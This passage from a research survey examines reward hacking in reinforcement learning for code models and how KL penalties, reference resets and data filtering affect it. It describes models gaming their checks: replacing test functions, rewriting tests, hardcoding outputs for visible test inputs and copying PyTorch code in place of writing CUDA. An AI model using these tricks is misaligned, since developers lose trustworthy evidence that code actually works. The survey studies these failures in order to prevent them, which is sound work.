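Filtering could account for much of the rise from 0.09% to 79%, so the rise is not clear proof of learning. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the starting model always solves a fifth of the problems, never solves the rest, and replaces the test function 0.09% of the time on all of them. On the unsolved problems, only answers that replace the test function would pass. Filtering would therefore leave only these hacks on four-fifths of the problems, and the overall rate would be about 80%.

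The correct answers are better evidence of learning, because in the first version's evaluation at least two-thirds of them replaced the test function when they did not need to. Another 14% of all answers solved the problem and also replaced the function. Adding the 79% gives 93%, so at most 7% could have been correct without replacing it.

Filtering would have left replacement of the test function very rare among correct programs, because a correct program earns the same reward with or without it. Replacement must have spread from problems where it was the only way to pass to problems the model could solve. The calculation uses held-out problems, whereas the theory concerns training prompts, but the researchers saw attempts to replace the test function in nearly all answers during training too.

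*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) reports similar growth in hacking in other models that could tamper with the grading of LeetCode problems, reaching 99.9% in Phi-4-mini and 78.9% in Llama-3.2-3B. On an evaluation they could not manipulate, the models solved only 1.2% and 1.9% of problems, fewer than before training. Filtering cannot make correct answers rarer on a training prompt, so if they also became rarer on the training prompts, the models had lost some of their ability, or at least their tendency, to write real solutions.

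Training on easier problems made models less likely to rely on the loophole. Wong and colleagues ran ten seeds for 400 steps on each of several training sets of equal size. On the standard set, where the starting model solved 20% of problems, exploits came to outnumber correct answers in all ten runs. On an easier set, where it solved 49%, this happened in six runs, and about 70 steps later on average. Doubling the length of the easy runs to 800 steps made little difference, which suggests that the easier problems had prevented exploits from becoming dominant in some runs and not just delayed it.

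### Exploits that did not spread

Other loopholes spread much more slowly. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes experiments on about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Each type had its own vulnerable verifier, and every prompt contained a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. A secure verifier checked whether the program was correct.

EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters using many variations of reinforcement learning. The models learned to exploit the verifiers very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the vulnerable and secure verifiers' rewards grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that run were genuine but buggy attempts at the task that passed because the tests were weak, much like Zhang's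 false positives.

The researchers then fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on 13 others. When the prompt told them to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, both found about 35% of the new ones. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS exploited about 25% of the problems and Qwen exploited fewer than 5%. Both models could find new exploits, but the training had made only GPT-OSS likely to use them unprompted.

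EleutherAI suspects that Qwen 3 models do not readily transfer the habit of exploiting loopholes from one problem to another. This is compatible with the LeetCode result, where Qwen 3 4B learned its exploit within 100 steps, because a single trick passed every LeetCode problem. The model did not need a general habit of looking for loopholes that would carry over from one kind of verifier to another.

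### Does the early log-probability of an exploit predict its growth?

If the starting model's likelihoods determined which exploits training would produce, a developer could measure those likelihoods in advance. EleutherAI later tested a version of this idea by training GPT-OSS 20B on some types of exploit and tracking its use of other types across checkpoints. On the test problems, the model's exploit rate rose from about 0.03% at the first checkpoint to 61% at the last.

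The researchers wanted to predict from the first few checkpoints which exploits would later exceed a rate of 10%. One candidate signal was the log-probability of sample exploit code placed directly after the prompt, with no reasoning in between. For each type of exploit, they fitted a line to the early values and used its slope as the prediction. They then calculated the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen exploit that later exceeded 10% has a higher slope than a randomly chosen one that did not. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1.

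The log-probabilities had an AUC of 0.50 with the earlier cut-off and 0.45 with the later one, no better than guessing, even though the task was easy. Most of the cases where no exploit emerged came from models trained on unrelated data, so a good signal only had to separate those models from models trained on exploits. Another signal, which used samples of reasoning that led towards exploits, had an AUC of 0.90 with the earlier cut-off and 1.00 with the later one.

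With only 16 cases, 6 of them exploits that emerged, the result does not rule out a modest relationship. It also covers only the change in log-probability over the first checkpoints, so an exploit that is relatively probable before training might still be more likely to spread.

The samples of reasoning also show why the probability of one exploit text can be misleading. To estimate how often the model would exploit a problem, the researchers supplied the opening words of reasoning aimed at an exploit, let the model continue, and weighted each result by how likely the model was to write those words itself. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was about 100,000 times too low because the model usually reached its exploits without starting from those words.

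Many early exploits seemed accidental. At one early checkpoint, 62.5% of 56 successful exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". At a later checkpoint, this was true of only 17% of 192 exploits. A model that is unlikely to plan to cheat may therefore still be likely to write code that cheats.

All of this comes from supervised training, in which researchers show the model exploits whether or not it would have written any itself. In reinforcement learning, an exploit gets no reward until the model samples it, so its initial probability should matter more, if that probability is measured as the total over all the texts and reasoning that lead to the exploit. An accidental exploit would be enough to start the reinforcement, because the verifier rewards it as much as a deliberate one.

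### Why the results differ

The training experiments differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Accepted wrong answers | Can the same trick pass many tasks? | Model size (parameters) | Training steps | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* | Ordinary bugs | No | 1–1.5 billion | 400–800 | Share flat or slightly falling |
| Helff and colleagues | Lists of examples | Yes, with new names each time | 7 billion | About 500 | Lists spread after about step 250 |
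| Wong and colleagues | Replaced test function | Yes, with almost the same code | 4 billion | 400 | Hacks outnumbered correct answers in 6 to 10 of 10 runs |
| EleutherAI | 26 types of exploit | Only on problems with the matching verifier | 8 and 14 billion | Varied | Slow growth, if any |

Differences in the type of shortcut fit the results best. Wrong answers became more common where one method could pass many tasks, but their share stayed the same where each was a separate bug. Rewarding a trick on one task may make it more likely on others, which would explain both this difference and why correct LeetCode answers began to include a replacement test function. The multiplication experiment varied only the type of shortcut, but its model had about 100,000 parameters. No study has done the same with full-sized language models.

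Task difficulty probably contributes as well. It is the only one of these factors that Wong and colleagues varied while keeping the loophole and the model the same, and easier problems prevented the takeover in four of ten runs. In Zhang's experiment, the Qwen model passed even the stronger tests about half the time during training, so there were usually correct programs to reinforce. Helff and colleagues' puzzles became so hard that most models rarely found the rule. Difficulty may also interact with the type of shortcut, since a reusable trick is first rewarded on problems the model cannot solve and can then spread to problems it can.

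The length of training cannot explain the differences by itself. The LeetCode model changed within 100 steps, while Zhang's models showed no growth after 800 steps. But a shortcut may still be too rare to detect when a short run ends. In Helff and colleagues' run, the gap between the two verifiers had not yet appeared at step 200.

Results across model sizes don't clearly answer the question either. A model with 4 billion parameters learned to replace its tests, while larger models from the same family were slow to learn EleutherAI's exploits. Among the GPT-5 models, the smallest wrote 368 lists and the largest wrote 4, perhaps because the largest could find the real rule more often. More capable models can exploit a verifier in more ways, but they also have less need to do so.

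All the models in these training runs had been trained further after pretraining. Zhang started from instruction-tuned models, Helff and colleagues started from one already fine-tuned for reasoning, and the LeetCode experiment started from Qwen 3 4B, which had also received further training. Qwen's starting rate of 0.09% therefore can't show how rarely a model trained only on human code would replace its tests. Some of the exploits may have come from the additional training, for example from contaminated fine-tuning data, rather than from the human code that the hypothesis relies on.

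## Can a stronger penalty or a better reference model keep the preference for general code?

Wong and colleagues listed a KL weight β of only 0.001 for training a model that learned to replace its own tests. A stronger penalty should slow the learning of such behavior, but it also discourages correct solutions that the model rarely writes at first, and it preserves whatever tendencies the reference model has.

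### Penalty weights in published recipes

Early work on training from human ratings used moderate penalty weights. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) got its best results with a weight (β) of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor results at both 0 and 2. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04 for mathematics. Two 2025 papers on reasoning models used smaller weights. *DeepSeek-R1* used 0.001 for a model trained on mathematics, code and logic, and *Through the Valley* used 0.0001 for small models.

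Others leave the penalty out. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) set β to zero when they trained a model to write code for graphics processors. *DeepTool* (2026), which trains models to use tools while they reason, also set β to zero, in runs of up to 1,000 steps. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used no penalty in their default settings.

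To compare these weights, suppose a model always gives the same answer, and the reference model assigns that answer a probability of 1 in 10 million. The model's divergence from the reference model is then 16.1 nats. The last column shows this divergence multiplied by β, which can be compared with the reward for a correct answer, often 1.

| Recipe | β | Penalty for always giving the 1-in-10-million answer |
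|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeekMath* | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | 0.01–0.02 | 0.16–0.32 |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| Wong and colleagues | 0.001 | 0.016 |
| *Through the Valley* | 0.0001 | 0.0016 |
| Baronio and colleagues, *DeepTool*, Jin and colleagues | 0 | 0 |

The usual reason for dropping the penalty is that it slows learning. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that it may not improve results. They report that the developers of two large open models, GLM-4.5 and Olmo 3, removed it, while Kimi K2's developers kept it to stabilise training of their large open model. Baronio and colleagues wanted their model to move freely away from its starting point.

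Some developers adjust the penalty to the task or the stage of training. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports that the best strength varies by domain, and that a weak penalty or none can work better for mathematics. This may not hold for code with weak tests. A mathematics checker that compares a final answer with the known one accepts few wrong answers, so a model that moves far from its reference has fewer shortcuts to learn than it would with weak tests.

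In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) kept the penalty while they first drew out a trillion-parameter model's reasoning, to stop the model from drifting too far. They removed the penalty in the next stage because they expected it to restrict exploration unnecessarily.

Removing the penalty doesn't necessarily erase the original preference. In the theoretical analysis of *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), a model trained without a penalty collapses onto the valid strategies that were most probable at the start. Gradient steps similarly strengthened existing preferences in the squaring example.

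### Why β alone says little

The optimum depends only on the ratio of the penalty coefficient β to the reward, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) therefore divides β by the reward scale before reporting it.

GRPO divides each answer's score by the standard deviation of the rewards in its group, so doubling every reward changes nothing, but the effective penalty varies between tasks. If half of a group of 16 answers pass and each pass earns 1, the standard deviation is 0.5, and a β of 0.04 acts like 0.02 would without the division. If only one answer passes, the standard deviation is 0.24, and the same β acts like 0.01. The penalty is therefore weaker on hard tasks, where a test-fitting program is most likely to be the only one that passes.

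Experiments with small models in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) fit this account. The researchers compared recipes by how many groups with a successful answer a run needed. Runs that both added a penalty with β = 1 and divided by the standard deviation needed about as many as runs that did neither.

The length of training also matters. The trained model and the reference model are identical at the start, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. The penalty therefore does not oppose the first steps towards a shortcut, and it grows stronger only as the models diverge. A short run may stay close to the reference model even without a penalty, as Zhang's models did on MBPP.

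Some developers also replace the reference model during training. *DeepSeek-R1* did this every 400 steps, using the latest version of the trained model. Ackermann and colleagues show what such resets do to the optimum. If each stage reaches its own optimum, the second multiplies the first stage's probabilities by exp(r/β) again, and after k stages:

π_k(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(k × r(y)/β)

This is the optimum for a single stage with weight β/k. The longest run in *DeepSeek-R1* lasted 10,400 steps, or 26 stages, so its β of 0.001 would be equivalent to a β of about 0.00004 relative to the original model.

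In theory, resetting the reference model to the current model preserves the odds between programs with equal rewards, because each stage of training between resets preserves them. In practice, if gradient steps have already made a shortcut more common, the next reference model includes that change. The penalty then keeps the model close to its new behavior instead of pulling it back toward the old behavior.

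### How strong would the penalty have to be?

The formula for the optimal policy gives a rough estimate of how strong the penalty must be. Suppose passing the tests earns a reward of 1, and the model can pass only by using a trick that the reference model uses 0.09% of the time, the starting rate in Wong and colleagues' experiment. The optimal policy then uses the trick less than 1% of the time only if β is at least 0.41. At a β of 0.04, it uses the trick almost every time.

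But the penalty holds back correct solutions in the same way as tricks. With β = 0.41, if a correct program is the only one that passes on another problem and it starts at 5%, it reaches only 37%. If it starts at 0.09%, it stays below 1%, as the trick does. A penalty this strong prevents most of the gains that reinforcement learning could bring on hard problems. Weakening it enough to recover those gains also allows the model to learn the trick.

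### Experiments with stronger penalties and alternatives

Ackermann and colleagues compared the KL penalty with two alternatives, reference resets and *gradient regularisation*. Gradient regularisation subtracts a multiple of the squared length of the reward's gradient from the objective. The gradient is long where a small change in the parameters changes the reward a lot, so this term steers training away from narrow peaks in the reward.

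They argue that errors in a reward often form such peaks. If true quality changes only gradually between similar answers, a reward that jumps sharply between two of them must be wrong somewhere. To apply the idea, they compute the gradient, move the parameters slightly along it, and compute it again. This lengthens an update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, which adds little to the 7.4 seconds needed to generate the answers. Their proof assumes continuous actions with Gaussian noise, which text doesn't have, so whether the method works for language models has to be tested experimentally.

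The most relevant experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The researchers trained two Qwen 2.5 models, scoring their final answers with either a rule or a small language model acting as a judge. The judge saw the correct answer but was easy to fool. Without regularisation, the smaller model learned to add brackets and made-up HTML tags that raised its score. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved.

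| Source of reward and model size | Before training | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, 0.5 billion parameters | 3.0 | 52.1 | 44.2 | 56.2 |
| Rule, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 72.9 | 72.4 | 75.7 |
| Judge, 0.5 billion | 3.0 | 20.7 | 24.2 | 41.0 |
| Judge, 1.5 billion | 37.5 | 1.9 | 55.5 | 67.8 |

When the judge provided the reward, the KL penalty kept the larger model from collapsing. When the reliable rule provided it, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by about eight points and didn't improve the larger model's. The penalty helped most where the reward was worst, which supports using it with weak tests. Its coefficient β was 0.05, and a response could earn 2 points for a correct answer and another 3 for good formatting.

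Gradient regularisation did better in every row of the table, though the comparison favours it somewhat. The researchers didn't tune β for these runs, and they don't report trying the KL penalty with the higher learning rate that helped gradient regularisation. The results for the larger model also come from single runs.

The methods were tuned more carefully on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano compared each model's answers with reference answers. The 3-billion-parameter model won 44.2% of comparisons without regularisation, 49.2% with resets, 52.8% with an ordinary KL penalty and 59.2% with gradient regularisation.

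Resets did better on a summarisation task, in which a larger reward model provided the true score. Each stage lasted 200 steps. Resets raised the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model from 62.2% to 78.1%, and that of a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model from 54.1% to 70.2%. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did about equally well with or without resets.

For the Pythia model, a weaker fixed penalty could not match the resets, even though the two have the same theoretical optimum, so the path of training also mattered. Lowering β in steps during training helped, but not as much as the resets. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the resets' gain to the later part of each stage, when the gradient shrinks and the reward model becomes more accurate on the model's answers.

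None of this shows that either alternative would preserve a preference for general code. Gradient regularisation doesn't use the reference model, and Ackermann and colleagues warn that it could favour a wrong answer if the reward around that answer is flat. Code that branches on the visible tests may well be such an answer, because it passes reliably on many tasks and small changes to it needn't affect the result.

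Another experiment suggests that a stronger penalty limits damage without preventing it. *Where to Look* (2026), which did not test shortcuts, trained a model to move through a scene towards a target viewpoint. The model's success rate fell from 24.8% to 9.4% with β = 0.01, and to 15.0% with the stronger penalty, β = 0.05.

After long training made their coding model write nonsense, Baronio and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.001 and 0.01. Both slowed learning without making it more stable. They do not report whether the penalty changed how often the model took shortcuts. The clearest measurement of the hack share comes from the tiny multiplication model, where a β of 0.3 restored the starting share.

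### A reference model that has learned to cheat

Developers often fine-tune a model on worked examples before reinforcement learning, then use the fine-tuned model as both the starting point and the reference. If some of the examples contain cheating, the reference model assigns cheating a higher probability.

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an arithmetic game. The model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It receives one file for its solution and another that contains the test, and it may edit both. It can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test so that any answer passes.

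The researchers collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, a common way to clean training data. But o4-mini sometimes cheated when it couldn't find an answer, and about 1.2% of the solutions that passed were cheats. Filtering by the test could not remove them because the test accepted them, and the optimum under a KL penalty keeps accepted errors for the same reason.

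Without this fine-tuning, two of eight models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B were not among them, but after being fine-tuned they learned to cheat too, and did so in more than 96% of their answers in the final evaluation. Both had almost never cheated when reinforcement learning began, so a low cheating rate after fine-tuning did not show that a model was safe. Llama 3.1 8B hardly cheated even after the same fine-tuning.

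To check whether the proportion of cheats mattered, the researchers fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples with 5%, 10% or 20% cheats. All three models took longer to start cheating when they saw fewer cheats. Two of them also ended with a lower rate of cheating, but Llama 3.2 3B reached about 80% whatever the proportion.

The examples also influenced which trick the model used. Qwen2.5-7B almost always rewrote the test, as o4-mini had sometimes done. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, changed the target to a number it could reach.

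The habit carried over to writing programs fitted to their tests. Khalifa and colleagues gave the trained models HumanEval problems with up to three visible tests and kept the rest hidden. For one problem, the visible tests required an output of 6 for the list `[1, 2, 3]` and 14 for `[1, 4, 9]`. The trained Qwen3-8B wrote a program that had a branch for each list and returned 0 for everything else.

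A language model counted the programs fitted to their tests among those that passed the visible tests. The count was meant to exclude programs with ordinary bugs. The share of fitted programs rose from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after fine-tuning and 17% after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final shares were between 10% and 14%.

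This is direct evidence that training on one task can make test-fitting programs more common on another, even when the two tricks share no code. The exact shares are less certain, because the judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels and the prompt told the models that only passing the test would count. The share can also rise when a model writes fewer genuine solutions, even if it doesn't write more hardcoded ones.

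A KL penalty towards the contaminated model would do little to stop this. Suppose that on a puzzle the model can't solve, a clean reference model cheats once in a million attempts and a contaminated one cheats once in a hundred. With a reward of 1 and β = 0.1, the optimal policy cheats about 2% of the time under the clean reference and 99.6% of the time under the contaminated one. The results differ, even though β is the same, because the fine-tuning has already made the cheat 10,000 times as likely in the contaminated reference.

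Removing every cheat from the fine-tuning data worked much better in Qwen2.5-7B, the one model where the researchers tried it. The model hardly cheated during reinforcement learning and ended up solving about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other remedy they tested. To find the cheats, the researchers had to check for the true answer, but only once, before training. Someone with an equivalent check for ordinary code could filter out test-fitting programs, though such a check is much harder to build for a compiler than for an arithmetic puzzle.

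Lowering the reward for detected cheating cut the share of hardcoded programs on HumanEval from 38% to as little as 15%. Instructions not to tamper with the test also reduced cheating, but the stricter version reduced the rate of genuine solutions to zero.

The same problem can arise between stages of one training run. After their first stage, Tang and colleagues sampled several answers to each problem, kept the shortest correct one, and fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the results. In mathematics, this shortened the reasoning and gave the next stage a stable start. With weak tests, the same procedure would also train shortcuts into the new starting model. Selecting the shortest answer would favour a program that lists the expected outputs wherever it takes less reasoning than the real algorithm.

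### A more capable starting model

A more capable model gives correct programs a higher probability, so it should use shortcuts less often. Baronio and colleagues changed models partly for this reason. Their task was to rewrite code that used PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as faster code in CUDA, a language for Nvidia's graphics processors. A correct program scored 0.3 plus its speed relative to the original, and an incorrect program scored zero.

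This task is hard for a model trained on human code because CUDA makes up less than 0.01% of the Stack, a large public pretraining dataset of code. The PyTorch version, meanwhile, is in the prompt, where the model can copy it. The first model, with 7 billion parameters, often did. Sometimes it added an error handler that ran the original PyTorch code if the new code failed, and sometimes it inherited the original method. These programs gave correct outputs on new inputs, so they weren't fitted to their tests, but like test-fitted programs, they avoided the task.

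The researchers suspect that the copies were often the only answers in their group to receive a reward, so GRPO's scoring reinforced them disproportionately. They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, to give training a better prior, but shortcuts still appeared. When a task asked for several operations to be combined, the model combined the easy ones and left the compute-heavy one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

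Stricter checks then gave zero reward to any answer that used PyTorch's built-in operations. After training over several rounds of feedback, the model produced a correct program for 82% of the test tasks, up from 56%, with 16 attempts of eight rounds each. The result shows that a stronger model was not enough by itself, but not how much the better prior contributed, because the researchers changed both the model and the checks and did not publish a controlled comparison of shortcut rates.

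### Rewarding likelihood directly

A developer could add likelihood to the reward instead of penalising departures from a reference model. The effect depends on which model supplies the likelihood.

Jin and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on 6,753 programming problems, using four measures of the model's own confidence as rewards in place of tests. One was the mean log-probability of the whole response, and the others measured how strongly the model favoured particular tokens at each step. The researchers compared the results with ordinary GRPO.

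The confidence rewards helped briefly and then hurt performance. The best of them reached 16.6% on LiveCodeBench at step 30, while GRPO with real tests reached 15.4% at step 100. But by then, responses under all four rewards had shrunk from about 7,300 tokens to roughly 1,000 or fewer and lost much of their reasoning. Under one reward, accuracy fell to 9.3% by step 200. In a separate comparison with longer responses, random rewards gave higher accuracy than any of the four.

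The mathematics explains why. If the reward is the log-probability that the trained model gives to its own answer, the average reward is:

sum of π(y) log π(y) = −H(π)

where H is the entropy, a measure of how varied the answers are. The maximum is zero, and a model reaches it by always writing the same text. That text could be the general program, the three branches or an empty file. The model can raise the reward simply by becoming more certain, without improving any answer. Jin and colleagues observed this, as confidence rose for right and wrong programs alike and became less useful for telling them apart.

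They also tried a KL penalty with β = 0.005. For the reward whose accuracy fell to 9.3% without the penalty, the penalised run had 13.0% at step 80, but the unpenalised run was 120 steps longer, so the comparison is uneven. With mean log-probability as the reward, final accuracy was 14.2% with the penalty and 13.9% without it. For another reward, final accuracy was lower with the penalty. Responses still became much shorter in every case, so the penalty changed or slowed the decline but did not prevent it.

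Qwen3-4B, a larger model, was an exception. It solved 41.5% of problems in one version of LiveCodeBench after training on a confidence reward, compared with 34.6% after GRPO, but the two methods were about equal on a newer version. A 7-billion-parameter coding model showed no such benefit, so size alone doesn't explain the result.

A frozen model would avoid the central flaw, because the model in training could not change the scores. Suppose the reward for passing stays at r, and the developer adds λ times the log-probability under the reference model, while keeping the KL penalty. Substituting this new reward into the formula for the optimum gives:

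π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(1 + λ/β) × exp(r(y)/β)

Among programs that pass, this is the power distribution from the earlier discussion of sampling, with α = 1 + λ/β. With λ equal to β, odds of 200 to 1 in favour of the general `square` become 40,000 to 1. An ordinary KL penalty only preserves the odds, because it combines two opposing terms:

−β × KL = β × (average log-probability under the reference model) + β × H(π)

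The first term already rewards answers that the reference model finds probable, and the second rewards variety. The extra reward shifts the balance between them in favour of the most probable answers.

Like sharpened sampling, the extra reward for log-probability favors probable answers whether or not they are right. Its weight, λ, also has to stay small. Suppose passing the tests is worth 1, the most probable failing program has a log-probability of −2, and the only correct program has one of −16.1. With any λ above about 0.07, the failing program has a higher total reward than the correct one.

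If the frozen model scores the code after reading the trained model's reasoning, that reasoning can include a plan to return the tested values, which makes a list of branches returning those values highly probable. Scoring the code directly after the prompt would prevent this, but it would also give a low score to any correct algorithm that the frozen model could find only by reasoning.
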